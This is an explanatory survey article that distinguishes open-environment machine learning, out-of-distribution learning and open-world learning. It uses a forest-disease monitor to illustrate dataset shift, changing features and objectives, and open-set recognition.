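# Open-environment machine learning, out-of-distribution learning and open-world learning: what each term covers and how they differ

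## What a learning system normally assumes will not change

Ordinary machine learning assumes that future data will resemble the training data, with the same categories, the same measurements and much the same mix of cases. Open-environment machine learning, out-of-distribution learning and open-world learning all study systems that meet conditions their training did not cover, and each drops part of this assumption. It is hard to tell which part from the name, because researchers use the terms in overlapping and sometimes contradictory ways.

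*Overview of the CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows the practical problem in a competition in reading chest X-rays. One of its two tasks, "Open-World Generalization", required systems to recognise six conditions, including goiter and scoliosis, for which the organisers had supplied no training labels. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 means that every affected image ranks above every unaffected one, the winning entry scored 0.81 on these six, against 0.93 on thirty conditions that did have training labels.

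In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) also place their work under open-world learning, but they study software agents that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer terminal. They took tasks that an agent could solve and changed one thing the solution depended on. For example, they made a directory read-only when the agent would normally write to it. The instructions and the test of success stayed the same, and nobody told the agent about the change. On one of three task sets, the average success rate of seven models fell from 84.1% to 53.4%.

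A system could do well on either test and badly on the other, because the X-ray task does not require it to notice a change or recover from one, and the terminal tasks do not require it to name a category without examples. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, use "open-world" differently, for long, messy, real-world tasks, such as publishing an iPhone app, that people judge by reading through what the agent did. Here "open" describes the setting of the test, and nothing has to change. Holder, Langley and colleagues (2025), in *Introduction to open-world AI*, acknowledge that others have used "open world" for out-of-distribution tasks and for unseen classes, but they study sudden, unannounced change that an agent must adapt to quickly.

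### Learning from labelled examples

All of these uses start from supervised classification, in which a program learns from examples to assign inputs to classes. Each example pairs a *feature vector* $x$, which is a list of measurements, with a *label* $y$, which is the correct class. From a training set of such pairs, $(x_1, y_1), \ldots, (x_m, y_m)$, the program learns a function $f: \mathcal{X} \to \mathcal{Y}$, where $\mathcal{X}$ is the space of possible feature vectors and $\mathcal{Y}$ is the set of possible labels.

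*Open-environment machine learning* (Zhou, 2022) uses the example of monitoring forest disease. A model learns to identify which disease is present from the signals of sensors in the forest. Let $x$ be the signals from one plot of trees, and $y$ the disease in that plot, or "healthy".

A flexible enough $f$ can reproduce every training label and still fail on the next plot, so developers hold back a test set. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describes this split as the simple trick that machine learning depends on, in which developers do as they like with the training data and rank models by their results on the test data.

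The trick depends on the examples being *independent and identically distributed*, or i.i.d. Independence means that one example carries no information about the next. Identical distribution means that all of them, past and future, come from a single probability distribution $P(x, y)$. (Readings five minutes apart from the same sensor strain the independence condition even in a quiet summer.) What a developer wants to know is the probability of error,

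$$R(f) = P\big(f(x) \neq y\big),$$

and the error rate on the test set estimates it. With 1,000 independent test examples and an error rate of 5%, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.7 percentage points. That margin covers only the luck of the draw from $P$. If the monitor later faces some other distribution, the margin no longer applies, and a larger test set from the same forest in the same month would not have helped.

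### Four fixed factors in one forest

Zhou lists four things that the standard set-up holds constant, including the data distribution. Zhou calls a task "close-environment" (more usually "closed-environment") when all four stay constant, and uses "open-environment machine learning" for learning when any of them may change. The forest example illustrates each kind of change.

| Factor | What a closed environment guarantees | How the guarantee fails in the forest |
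|---|---|---|
| Classes | Every correct label is already in $\mathcal{Y}$ | An invasive insect, never recorded in the region, brings a new disease |
| Features | Every input has the same measurements | A sensor's battery runs out, or staff install additional sensors |
| Distribution | Training data and later data come from one distribution | A monitor built on summer signals has to work in other seasons |
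| Objective | One measure of performance, fixed beforehand | Once accuracy is high enough, saving energy becomes the goal |

Zhou illustrates the fourth change with a related problem, the dispatch of sensors, but it also applies to the forest example. The changes differ a good deal in how much they disrupt the system. If a known disease dies out, the monitor can simply leave that label unused, whereas a failed sensor leaves a gap in every later input from that spot. A switch of objective doesn't affect the data, so the old model stays exactly as accurate as before, but it may be the wrong model for the new objective. The changes can also happen together, as when a new season brings the pest.

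The guarantee that no new classes will appear is also called the closed-world assumption, an older term from logic and databases. There, it means treating a statement as false if the stored facts do not establish it. For example, if a timetable shows no flight from Oslo to Quito, there is assumed to be none. In machine learning, according to *AI Autonomy* (2022), it means assuming that every class that appears in use also appeared in training. When the assumption fails, a database answers "no" about the missing fact, while an ordinary classifier, which has no such answer, labels a new disease as one of those it was trained on, sometimes with high confidence.

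*Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) calls this the closed set assumption and uses both "open set" and "open world" to mean that the assumption does not hold. In that usage, an open world is one with extra classes, and the term does not cover dead batteries or changed goals.

### How a distribution can shift

"The distribution changed" is still imprecise, because $P(x, y)$ can change in ways that call for different remedies. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, found that researchers used different names for the same change and the same name for different changes. They proposed the term *dataset shift* for any difference between the training and test distributions. Researchers usually subdivide dataset shift by factoring the joint distribution as either $P(y \mid x)P(x)$ or $P(x \mid y)P(y)$ and identifying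 which factor changed.

*Covariate shift* is a change in the inputs alone:

$$P_{\text{train}}(y \mid x) = P_{\text{test}}(y \mid x), \qquad P_{\text{train}}(x) \neq P_{\text{test}}(x).$$

Suppose the monitor predicts a fungal disease from temperature and humidity. A cooler month changes how often different readings occur, but not the risk of disease at any given reading.

*Prior probability shift*, or *label shift*, is a change in how common the classes are:

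$$P_{\text{train}}(x \mid y) = P_{\text{test}}(x \mid y), \qquad P_{\text{train}}(y) \neq P_{\text{test}}(y).$$

The disease spreads to more plots, and an infected plot gives off the same signals as before.

*Concept drift*, in the narrow sense, is a change in the relation between inputs and labels:

$$P_{\text{train}}(y \mid x) \neq P_{\text{test}}(y \mid x).$$

Discoloured leaves may point to disease in July and to ordinary leaf fall in October.

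Label shift can change a monitor's accuracy even when the monitor and the signals of sick and healthy trees stay the same. Suppose a certain signal appears over 80% of diseased plots and 10% of healthy ones, and the monitor reports disease whenever the signal appears. In summer 10% of plots are diseased, and by autumn 40% are. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a plot with the signal is diseased rises from 47% to 84%, while the monitor's accuracy falls from 89% to 86%. A developer who watches only accuracy could mistake this drop for a change in the disease itself. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) warns that automatic drift detectors that track accuracy or error can raise an alarm when only the class balance has shifted.

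Zhou's article gives a formula for prior probability shift that holds $P(y \mid x)$ fixed, whereas the conventional definition holds $P(x \mid y)$ fixed. In the forest calculation, $P(y \mid x)$ went from 47% to 84%. If it did stay fixed, the class proportions could change only because the inputs had changed, and prior shift would be a special case of covariate shift. The two versions agree when the classes never overlap, but Zhou's formula is probably a slip, since *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which Zhou co-wrote, uses the conventional definition. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) has the same formula as Zhou's article.

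Concept drift is the least settled of the three terms. Its formula, taken literally, also covers the autumn outbreak, because $P(y \mid x)$ changed there. Moreno-Torres and colleagues avoid this overlap by adding conditions. When the features determine the class, as in card fraud, they require $P(x)$ to stay the same. When the class determines the features, as disease determines symptoms, they require $P(x \mid y)$ to change while $P(y)$ stays the same. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) instead applies the term to any change in the joint distribution.

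*A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (Cossu, Giannini and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *real drift*, which changes the correct label of inputs like those already seen, from *virtual drift*, which brings new kinds of input without changing the correct labels of earlier ones. Virtual drift may also introduce new labels, so a new disease could count as a drift in the distribution, whereas Zhou treats new classes as a separate factor.

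These definitions matter because a remedy for one shift can fail silently under another. Under label shift, a developer can work out the new prevalence without new labels. If the monitor reports disease in 38% of plots, and $p$ is the share that is really diseased, then $0.8p + 0.1(1 - p) = 0.38$, which gives $p = 0.4$. Bai and colleagues use the many-class version of this equation and explicitly assume that no new classes appear. If the invasive pest, and not the familiar disease, had caused the additional reports, the equation would still return 40%, and a forester who trusted it would treat pest-damaged trees for the disease. For concept drift, according to *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023), no method can be robust to arbitrary changes in the relation between inputs and labels, so a later phase of learning has to supply information about the change, possibly through new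 labelled examples.

### Known or unknown, once or continually, reject or adapt

The problem a system faces depends on which factor changed and on whether anyone anticipated the change. The organisers of the X-ray competition picked their six conditions beforehand, and medical text describes all six. Dong and colleagues suggest that the winning system did well because its training had tied images to such text. If an insect has never been recorded in the region, however, nobody has put it on the list, and the developer does not know which description to supply. An unseen class, which has no training examples, is therefore *known* if someone has named or described it in advance and *unknown* if nobody has anticipated it. The same distinction applies to the other factors. A developer who expects winter can collect winter data or imitate them. Zhou objects to artificial training examples as a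 general solution because they work only for users who know, or can at least estimate, what will change and how.

Changes also differ in whether they happen once or keep happening. The formulas above compare one training distribution with one test distribution, so a developer has only one change to deal with. A monitor that runs for years receives a *data stream*, which is data that arrive over time and that nobody can store or revisit in full. *The Window Dilemma* (2026) contrasts conventional learning, where every example comes from one distribution $\mathcal{D}$, with a stream, where the $i$-th example may come from its own distribution $\mathcal{D}_i$. Change can be abrupt, like the arrival of the pest, or gradual. It can also recur with the seasons, in which case last winter's model is worth keeping.

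Streams also change the conditions under which a system learns. Cossu and colleagues describe a regime in which the learner may process each example only once, with little memory, and must be ready to predict at any moment. There is no separate test set. The model predicts each label, then receives the correct one and learns from it. In a forest, though, correct labels may come late or never. A neural network that keeps training only on new data can also lose what it learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

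A system can respond to a change by *rejecting* or *adapting*. A monitor that only rejects the new disease declines to give it one of the old names. This protects the user from a wrong diagnosis, but the hundredth case of the disease is still labelled "unknown", like the first. A system that adapts changes to handle the new situation. The problem statement in *Hyperbolic Geometry for Open-World Object Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery* (2026) includes both. A detector marks unfamiliar objects in an image as "unknown", an annotator names the ones of interest, and the detector adds those classes to its list without retraining from scratch or losing the old ones.

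In the terminal tasks, adapting means revising a plan partway through a job. Singh and colleagues give credit only for completing the original task, so an agent that correctly reports a read-only directory and then stops has failed. In the X-ray competition, a system scores each image for six conditions named in advance. It cannot answer "unknown", and it does not need to change during the test.

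## Open-environment machine learning as Zhou defines it

In a 2022 article in *National Science Review*, Zhou defines open-environment machine learning as machine learning that can handle changes in important factors of the learning process. These factors are typically classes, features, distribution and objective, but the definition allows for others. Zhou had in mind systems such as a forest monitor that runs for years and has to change while it is in use.

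Zhou introduces data streams in the tasks, not in the definition of open-environment learning. In the tasks on new classes and changing features, a developer trains a model on some initial data and then uses it on inputs that arrive one after another. The model has to keep predicting, and the developer has to be able to update it from the new data, ideally without storing everything that has come in. Fifty sensors that report every five minutes produce more than five million readings a year, so retraining on the full record after every change soon takes too much computation. Training a neural network on only the new readings takes little computation but causes catastrophic forgetting. Zhou prefers methods that don't store all their data, but methods that do still count as open-environment learning.

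Zhou concedes that learning is sometimes impossible when classes, features or distributions change, and in each case adds an assumption that makes it possible. For new classes, such as a new disease, the new cases must look more unusual than odd cases of known diseases. For changing features, such as replaced sensors, the old and new sets must overlap, either because some old sensors survive or because both sets run together for a while. For changing distributions, recent data must resemble current data. Results about open-environment learning therefore depend on assumptions of this kind and don't cover arbitrary change.

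### "Open world" and "open environment"

Zhou relates open-environment machine learning to an older term, "open-world machine learning". Other researchers had used that term for learning with unseen classes or with out-of-distribution (OOD) data, which come from a distribution other than the training one. Zhou treats learning with unseen classes as a closed-environment problem if the classes are known in advance, and as a case of emerging new classes if they are not. OOD data fall under changing distributions, though a single different distribution is simpler than one that changes over time.

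By this rule, the "Open-World Generalization" task in the X-ray competition is a closed-environment task with respect to its classes, because the organisers named all six conditions beforehand.

The comparison of distributions needs a qualification. A monitor that moves once from summer to winter does face a simpler change than one that runs through ten years of weather. But a system on a stream may get the correct label after each prediction and learn from it, whereas a system tested once on winter data may get no labels at all. The simpler change can then be the harder problem. (New classes produce OOD inputs too, so the place that Zhou gives OOD data is itself open to dispute.)

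In the first preprint, dated 1 June 2022, Zhou had not yet separated "world" from "environment". The title was already "Open Environment Machine Learning", but the abstract contrasted "close world scenarios" with "open world scenarios" and called the move from one to the other a grand challenge. The remark on naming was in a footnote, which placed a class known in advance within "closed-world studies". In the revised preprint of 9 August, Zhou replaced "world" with "environment" throughout the abstract. The journal version has the same wording, with the remark in the main text. Zhou gives no reason for the change, but it removed an ambiguity, since the June version had used "open world" for the broad subject of the article and, in the footnote, for two narrower ones. A reader of only the June version could fairly conclude that "open world" and "open environment" mean the same thing.

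The remark also leaves out part of the older usage. Eight months before the preprint, *Towards Open-World Feature Extrapolation* (Wu, Yang and Yan, 2021) applied "open-world" to new features. In its example, a model that predicts income from age and occupation must then take account of education as well, without retraining. The method links features through the records they share and computes a numerical representation of the new feature from those of its neighbours. Its accuracy was on average 29.8% higher than that of simpler ways of filling in the new feature. The labels stay fixed and no feature disappears, so the problem covers only half of what happens to the sensors in the forest.

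The older term, "open-world machine learning", has since widened further. *Information Theory in Open-world Machine Learning Foundations, Frameworks, and Future Direction* (2025) also applies it to shifting distributions and continual learning. Zhou's term remains distinctive because its one list also includes features that vanish and objectives that change.

### When sensors fail and others arrive

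When the old and new data share no features, Zhou sees no choice but to train a new model from scratch. The main method in the article, from Hou and Zhou's *One-Pass Learning with Incremental and Decremental Features* (2016), assumes that some features remain.

Suppose each spot in the forest starts with ten sensors. Four will run out of battery, six will keep working, and the staff will later add three new ones. In phase one the feature set is $\mathcal{X} = \mathcal{X}^{de} \cup \mathcal{X}^{s}$, where $\mathcal{X}^{de}$ holds the four "decremental" features and $\mathcal{X}^{s}$ holds the six that remain. In phase two it is $\hat{\mathcal{X}} = \mathcal{X}^{s} \cup \mathcal{X}^{in}$, where $\mathcal{X}^{in}$ holds the three new features.

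During phase one the developer trains two linear models together. The full model, with weights $w$, uses all ten readings $x_i$. The survivor model, with weights $w^s$, uses only the six readings $x_i^s$. Training picks both sets of weights to minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{T_1}(\langle w, x_i\rangle - y_i)^2 + \sum_{i=1}^{T_1}(\langle w^s, x_i^s\rangle - y_i)^2 + \alpha\sum_{i=1}^{T_1}(\langle w, x_i\rangle - \langle w^s, x_i^s\rangle)^2 + \gamma\big(\|w\|^2 + \|w^s\|^2\big).$$

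Here $T_1$ is the number of examples in phase one, and $\langle w, x_i\rangle$ is the model's prediction, a weighted sum of the readings. The first sum penalises the full model's errors, and the second penalises the survivor model's. The third penalises disagreement between the two models, and $\alpha$ sets how heavily. The last term keeps the weights small, which limits overfitting. Zhou describes the process as "compressing" helpful information from the full model into the survivor model, so that the full model acts as a teacher.

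When the four batteries run out, the full model no longer has all its inputs, but the survivor model runs as before. The developer trains a third model on the nine sensors now working and combines its predictions with those of the survivor model. Hou and Zhou keep the survivor model because the third model starts with few labelled examples and would tend to overfit on its own. In their version, the new classifiers take the survivor model's predictions as an input, along with the readings from the new sensors.

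The method also meets the storage requirement. For this linear version, Hou and Zhou show that the best weights depend on the data only through two matrices of running sums. The developer can update the sums with each new batch of readings, then discard the batch, and still get the same weights as if all the data had been kept. With four vanishing sensors, six surviving ones and three classes, the matrices hold 304 numbers in total, however many readings the monitor has taken.

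In this linear version, though, the full model affects the survivor model less than the description suggests. Suppose one sensor will survive, with readings $s = (1, 1, -1, -1)$ over four plots, another will fail, with readings $d = (2, 0, 0, -2)$, and the disease score is their sum, $y = (3, 1, -1, -3)$. A least-squares fit to $s$ alone gives $s$ a weight of 2, with 1 for its own contribution and 1 because it stands in for $d$, which tends to rise with $s$. Adding the disagreement term with $\alpha = 1$ and $\gamma = 0$ leaves the survivor model's weight at 2 and changes only the full model, whose weights go from 1 and 1 to 1.5 on $s$ and 0.5 on $d$.

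The same happens with any data and any $\alpha$ when $\gamma = 0$, because the best linear fit to the full model's predictions is also the best linear fit to the labels. The disagreement term can make a difference when $\gamma$ is above zero or with other kinds of model. But when $\gamma$ is close to zero, the benefit comes almost entirely from keeping the survivor model, which has learned from all the labelled data of phase one.

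The developer also has to know during phase one which sensors will survive, since otherwise there is no $x_i^s$ to train on. This is hard to reconcile with Zhou's premise that one can hardly know in advance what will change. The linear version can avoid the problem because the running sums for all ten sensors contain the sums for any six, so the developer can select the right entries after the batteries die. This method doesn't work for a neural network. Zhou cites later studies in which features appear and disappear at unpredictable times.

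If no sensor survives, the old model can still help if the staff install the new sensors shortly before the old ones fail. From readings taken while both sets are running, the developer can learn a mapping $\psi: \hat{\mathcal{X}} \to \mathcal{X}$, which estimates what the old sensors would have recorded. The old model then makes predictions from the estimates $\psi(\hat{x})$, where $\hat{x}$ is a set of readings from the new sensors, and the developer combines these predictions with those of a new model. Zhou cites a proof that the total loss of a weighted combination is comparable to that of whichever model does better.

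Other researchers study the same problem without using Zhou's term. *Towards Utilitarian Online Learning* (He, Schreckenberger and colleagues, 2023) reviews work on "open feature spaces", which it traces back to 2006. The review found separate communities that used their own assumptions, datasets and measures and communicated little with each other. In He and colleagues' formulation, the number of features may change at every step, whereas Hou and Zhou allow for a single change.

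One family of methods in the review gives a new sensor no weight until the prediction from the other sensors turns out wrong. He and colleagues point out that these methods cannot handle a sensor that disappears, and may even keep assigning weight to it. Another family reconstructs the missing reading from sensors that previously varied with it, which works only if the failed sensor was partly redundant.

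*Feature Incremental Clustering with Generalization Bounds* (2026) extends the two-stage set-up to clustering, which groups data without labels. Its example is activity recognition in a "dynamic open environment", where the system keeps its existing sensors and gains four more.

### When the goal changes

Different performance measures can rank the same models differently. In summer, the forest monitor from the earlier calculation finds 80% of the diseased plots and has an accuracy of 89%. Only 10% of plots are diseased, so a program that labels every plot healthy has an accuracy of 90%. On the F1 measure, which combines the share of diseased plots that a model finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, the monitor scores 0.59 and the other program scores 0. Switching from accuracy to F1 therefore reverses the ranking, even though the forest is the same.

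Zhou writes that few researchers have studied changing objectives. It is difficult to move a trained model smoothly from one objective to another without collecting new data and starting again. One approach is to adapt the existing model, relying on the relationships between many performance measures. In a simple case, the monitor gives each plot a score and reports disease above some threshold. A forester who begins to care more about missed infections can lower the threshold and leave the rest of the model alone. Zhou also cites a more general technique that uses auxiliary classifiers to optimise a wide range of measures with little computation. Saving energy is a harder objective to reach this way because it may require switching off sensors, which also changes the features.

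The other approach uses *Pareto optimization* to pursue several objectives, $M_1, \ldots, M_n$, from the beginning, where smaller values are better. Usually no single model is best on all of them, so the developer looks for the *Pareto front*, the set of models that no other model beats on one objective without doing worse on another. Suppose monitor A has an error rate of 5% and uses 10 watts, monitor B has 8% and uses 4 watts, and monitor C has 9% and uses 6 watts. A and B are on the front, but C is not, because B has a lower error rate and uses less power. A forester who has A and B ready can start with A and switch to B when saving energy becomes the priority.

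Zhou notes that Pareto optimization works only if the developer knows the objectives in advance. Open-environment learning therefore includes objectives known in advance, even though it excludes classes known in advance. If it excluded such objectives too, much of the work on Pareto optimization would fall outside the term, leaving only cases where the new goal comes as a surprise and cases where users cannot put their goal into words. For the second kind of case, Zhou describes methods that learn from comparisons, such as a user's preference for one model over another. These methods assume that the hidden goal is some combination of simpler, known ones.

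### Continual learning and reinforcement learning

Continual learning, which studies how a model can learn a series of things without losing the earlier ones, seems similar to open-environment machine learning. Zhou objects that its methods generally need offline training and many passes over large batches of data, which takes too many computing resources on a long stream. This objection applies more to the methods of 2022 than to the problem they address, and it is now dated. For example, the streaming setting that Cossu and colleagues describe allows a model to see each example only once and use little memory.

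Unknown classes no longer separate the two fields either. Li's (2026) Leiden doctoral thesis, *Open-world Continual Learning via Knowledge Transfer*, combines lifelong adaptation, the discovery of unknown classes and the preservation of old knowledge in a single problem. Li's summary of that problem does not obviously cover sensors that fail, and it covers a changed goal only if the change creates a new task.

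In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward in each situation. Zhou argues that a change can make this exploration useless, because the agent explored a problem that no longer exists. Zhou adds that some agents can adapt to a changed environment, but only if the changes are not frequent or continuous. Holder and colleagues also find reinforcement learning ill suited to their open worlds, but their reason is that it typically needs millions of iterations, while an agent that faces a sudden change has little time and little experience.

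The contrast holds for an agent that learns in one fixed problem, but it does not exclude all reinforcement learning from the term. A year later, researchers from Zhou's laboratory in Nanjing applied the term to reinforcement learning in *A Survey of Progress on Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Environment* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which starts from the same four kinds of change. The work they count as open-environment includes continual reinforcement learning and the transfer of learned behaviour from simulation to the real world.

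Yuan and colleagues study teams of agents that learn together. Each agent's surroundings keep changing because its teammates are learning too, even when nothing outside the team changes. So reinforcement learners do face the continuous change that Zhou saw as their limit. They do not yet handle it well, and Yuan and colleagues judge that work on teams in open environments still fits most real applications poorly. The word "environment" can also mislead, because in reinforcement learning it means whatever the agent acts on and receives rewards from, which may be entirely fixed.

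### Who uses the term

Li and Cherukuri (2023), who work in Australia and India, welcomed the framework in *Embrace open-environment machine learning for robust AI*, a commentary in the same journal. They regard the framework as a step towards artificial general intelligence and a good match for automated machine learning (AutoML), in which software builds and tunes models and has to cope with data that change over time.

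Zhou presents good performance in both common and rare cases as a criterion one hopes a model will satisfy, but does not prove that any method satisfies it in general. Zhou also writes that methods for new classes rest mostly on heuristics and that a thorough theory of changing features is lacking. The article therefore does not support the commentary by Li and Cherukuri, which describes the criterion as the first theoretical framework to allow guaranteed results whatever changes occur.

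Li and Cherukuri also shorten the name to "OpenML", where Zhou wrote "open ML". OpenML is also the name of an established online platform where researchers share datasets, code and results. *OpenML*, a 2025 article, covers ten years of the platform and more than a thousand papers. The "open" in the platform's name refers to open sharing, not to changing conditions, so a literature search for "OpenML" will mix two unrelated subjects.

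Research on tabular data has adopted Zhou's four categories directly. *TabFSBench* (2025) uses them and the abbreviation "Open ML", but focuses on features that appear or vanish. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) uses the same four categories to evaluate a model for tabular data.

Other recent papers use the term differently. Guo's *Robust semi-supervised learning in open environments* covers mismatches between labelled and unlabelled training data, which may differ in classes, features or distribution. Adding the unlabelled data can then make a model perform worse than training on the labelled data alone. Nothing in this problem has to change over time. *Beyond Predefined Learning Objects* (2026), a robot-learning paper, includes new features, unknown categories and alternative routines of action among the changes in its open environment. Alternative routines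 of action fit Zhou's broad definition but are not among the four changes Zhou lists.

Some authors outside Zhou's circle have adopted the idea of a closed environment without using the name "open-environment machine learning". *Managing the unknown in machine learning*, a survey from Spain by Barcina-Blanco, Lobo and colleagues (2024), describes closed environments as ones with fixed tasks, classes, features, distributions or objectives. It organises the literature under the phrase in its title and concentrates on unknown classes.

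New umbrella names continue to appear. *Evolving Machine Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* proposes "evolving machine learning" for work on drift, forgetting and adaptation to streams. In *Online Learning in Open Data Space*, Cao, Qin and colleagues deal with classes and features that change together. They say earlier methods for this either store a great deal of data or handle only one of the two changes. Zhou had acknowledged the same gap in his article, which treats each change separately although they often occur together in practice.

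Zhou cites a survey led by Jitendra Parmar as an example of "open-world machine learning" in the sense of learning with unseen classes. *OpenCML* (Parmar and Thakur, 2025) still uses this older name for a system that finds unknown classes and adds them one group at a time.

Holder and colleagues describe open-environment machine learning as a general term for OOD tasks and unseen classes, but Zhou's definition also covers changing features and objectives. They prefer a broad sense of "open world" and treat OOD tasks and unseen classes as special cases of open-world AI. Zhou, by contrast, had earlier placed open-world machine learning, in its older senses, under closed-environment or open-environment learning.

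## Learning with unseen classes: rejecting, discovering and adding them

Learning with unseen classes, one of the older senses of "open-world machine learning", covers several tasks. They differ in what the developer knows about the new classes and in whether the system must reject them, group them or learn them. Most combinations of these two factors have their own name.

### What the developer knows and what the system must do

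*Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (Geng, Huang and Chen, 2018) divides classes into four kinds, with names adapted from Donald Rumsfeld's remark about "known knowns". A *known known* class has labelled examples. A *known unknown* class consists of labelled examples that serve only as "none of the above", such as background images. An *unknown known* class has a description but no examples, like the six conditions in the X-ray competition. An *unknown unknown* class has neither examples nor a description, like the insect that nobody has recorded in the region.

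| Task | Information about new classes | What the system must do |
|---|---|---|
| Classification with a reject option | None, because no new class is supposed to occur | Classify inputs, but decline doubtful ones |
| Zero-shot learning | Descriptions or attributes, but no examples | Assign inputs to the described classes |
| Open-set recognition | None | Classify inputs from known classes and reject the rest |
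| Novel class discovery | Unlabelled examples | Sort the examples into new classes |
| Class-incremental learning | Labelled examples, a few classes at a time | Add the new classes and keep the old ones |
| Open-world recognition | None at first, then labels for rejected inputs | Reject inputs, obtain labels and add the classes |
| Learning with emerging new classes | None at first, and perhaps no labels later | Detect and add classes on a stream, ideally without storing all the data |

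With either a reject option or open-set recognition, a system sometimes answers "don't know". But Boult and colleagues argue in *Learning and the Unknown* that a reject option is not enough for unknown classes, because the system may not be uncertain about an unknown input. Suppose a monitor takes one reading per plot and knows two diseases, rust, with an average reading of 0, and blight, with an average of 2. It gives each disease a weight of $e^{-d^2/2}$, where $d$ is the distance between the reading and that disease's average, and divides each weight by the total to get a probability. At a reading of 1, each disease gets 50%, so the monitor answers "don't know". At a reading of 10, far from both averages, blight gets more than 99.9999% because 10 is closer to 2 than to 0. Bendale and Boult (2014) identify this weakness in classifiers that compare inputs with class averages in *Towards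 Open World Recognition*.

Zero-shot learning needs information that links the new classes to the old ones, which Zhou calls side information. Zhou argues that methods for emerging new classes can be more general because they don't need it, and that researchers can convert them for zero-shot use. The conversion would have to add side information, though, because a method without it might separate scoliosis from the other X-ray findings but could not name the group.

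A system may meet both unseen classes that have been described to it and classes that were not anticipated. *Learning to Identify Seen Unseen and Unknown in the Open World* proposes a task that includes both kinds alongside seen classes. It uses "unseen" only for the described classes and calls the unanticipated ones "unknown", so its "unseen" is narrower than the everyday sense of the word.

Novel class discovery finds new classes, and class-incremental learning adds them to a classifier. In class-incremental learning, as *AI Autonomy* defines it, classes arrive in successive tasks, and one model must distinguish all the classes so far without being told which task an input belongs to. Zhou points out that this research generally assumed that somebody had already identified the new class. Discovery produces only an unnamed group, which the classifier must then learn in a separate step.

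### Open space risk

Open-set recognition needs some penalty for assigning known labels far from the training data. Geng and colleagues credit Scheirer and colleagues with the first formal treatment, which introduced *open space risk*. In Bendale and Boult's version, *open space* $\mathcal{O}$ is everything farther than a distance $r$ from any training example of a known class, within a large ball $S_o$ that also contains the examples. For a class $y$ with recognition function $f_y$, let $V(A) = \int_A f_y(x)\,dx$ measure how much of a region $A$ the system accepts as $y$. The risk is then

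$$R_{\mathcal{O}}(f) = \frac{V(\mathcal{O})}{V(S_o)}.$$

If $f_y(x)$ is 1 where the system recognises the class and 0 elsewhere, this is the share of the accepted region that lies in open space.

Suppose readings run from 0 to 20, the training examples of blight are at 4, 5 and 6, and $r = 1$. The region near the examples then runs from 3 to 7, and everything else is open space. A monitor that reports blight for every reading above 3 covers a length of 17, of which 13 is open space, so its risk is $13/17$, or 0.76. A monitor that reports blight only between 3 and 8 has a risk of $1/5$, or 0.2. Both classify the training examples correctly, so they have the same training error.

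Open-set recognition therefore minimises $R_{\mathcal{O}}(f) + \lambda_r R_{\mathcal{E}}(f)$, where $R_{\mathcal{E}}$ is the error on the training data and $\lambda_r$ sets its weight. Minimising open space risk alone would be easy but not very useful. A monitor that accepted only readings between 4.9 and 5.1 would have no open space risk but would miss most of the blight. Bendale and Boult prove that a suitable threshold can reduce the risk to any desired level, but warn that a model with zero risk may generalise little or not at all.

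The formula measures volume and doesn't account for where new classes appear. If the new pest produces readings around 5, the monitor with the narrow range calls every case blight, and its open space risk is still zero. Jafarzadeh, Dhamija and colleagues, who work in Boult's laboratory, no longer include a bound on this risk in their definitions in *A Review of Open-World Learning and Steps Toward Open-World Learning Without Labels* (2020). They argue that modern networks with normalised features keep every input within a bounded region, so almost any algorithm can be said to have bounded risk. They also cite a suggestion that overlap between classes in these features may be a bigger problem than inputs far from the training data.

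Researchers also use a measure called *openness*, which describes the test and not the classifier. Geng and colleagues define it as

$$O^* = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2|C_{TR}|}{|C_{TR}| + |C_{TE}|}},$$

where $|C_{TR}|$ is the number of classes in training and $|C_{TE}|$ the number in testing. They revised an earlier formula that could give negative values. If a monitor trained on three diseases faces those three and one new one, openness is 0.07, and with three new ones it is 0.18. The measure depends only on the number of classes, so a test with one easily recognised new disease gets the same score as a test with one that closely resembles blight.

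### Open-world recognition, piece by piece

An open-set recogniser never learns the classes it rejects. Bendale and Boult define open-world recognition to include this learning. At time $t$ the system has a set of known classes $\mathcal{K}_t$, and it uses the label 0 for "unknown". A solution to the problem consists of these parts:

- The *recognition function* $F$ gives each input a known class or the label 0. It uses one scoring function per known class, $f_1, f_2, \ldots$, whose scores form a vector $\varphi(x)$. Each scoring function has to keep open space risk under control.
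- The *novelty detector* $\nu$ decides from the scores whether the input belongs to any known class. In a simple version, it accepts an input if the highest score is above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, scores of 0.7 for rust and 0.2 for blight give "rust", and scores of 0.3 and 0.2 give 0.
- The *labelling process* $L$ supplies labels for the inputs that received a 0. If the labels include $m$ new classes, these join the known ones to form $\mathcal{K}_{t+1}$.
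- The *incremental learner* $I$ adds $m$ scoring functions to $\varphi$, one for each new class.

The incremental learner has to work at scale. Bendale and Boult note that training a neural network on 1,000 image classes took five or six days at the time, so retraining from scratch for every new class was impractical.

They would ideally automate all of these steps but assume that humans supply the labels. In the forest, the monitor is only an open-set recogniser until an expert inspects the rejected plots and identifies the insect.

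This definition does not mention catastrophic forgetting. Kamath, Mitchell and colleagues (2024) make the same observation in *BOWLL* about what they call the original definition of open-world learning, which lets data accumulate. The omission matters little for Bendale and Boult's own method, which compares inputs with class averages. Adding a disease means computing one more average, and the old averages do not change as long as the features stay fixed. However, training all of a neural network's weights on the new disease can make it worse at recognizing the old classes.

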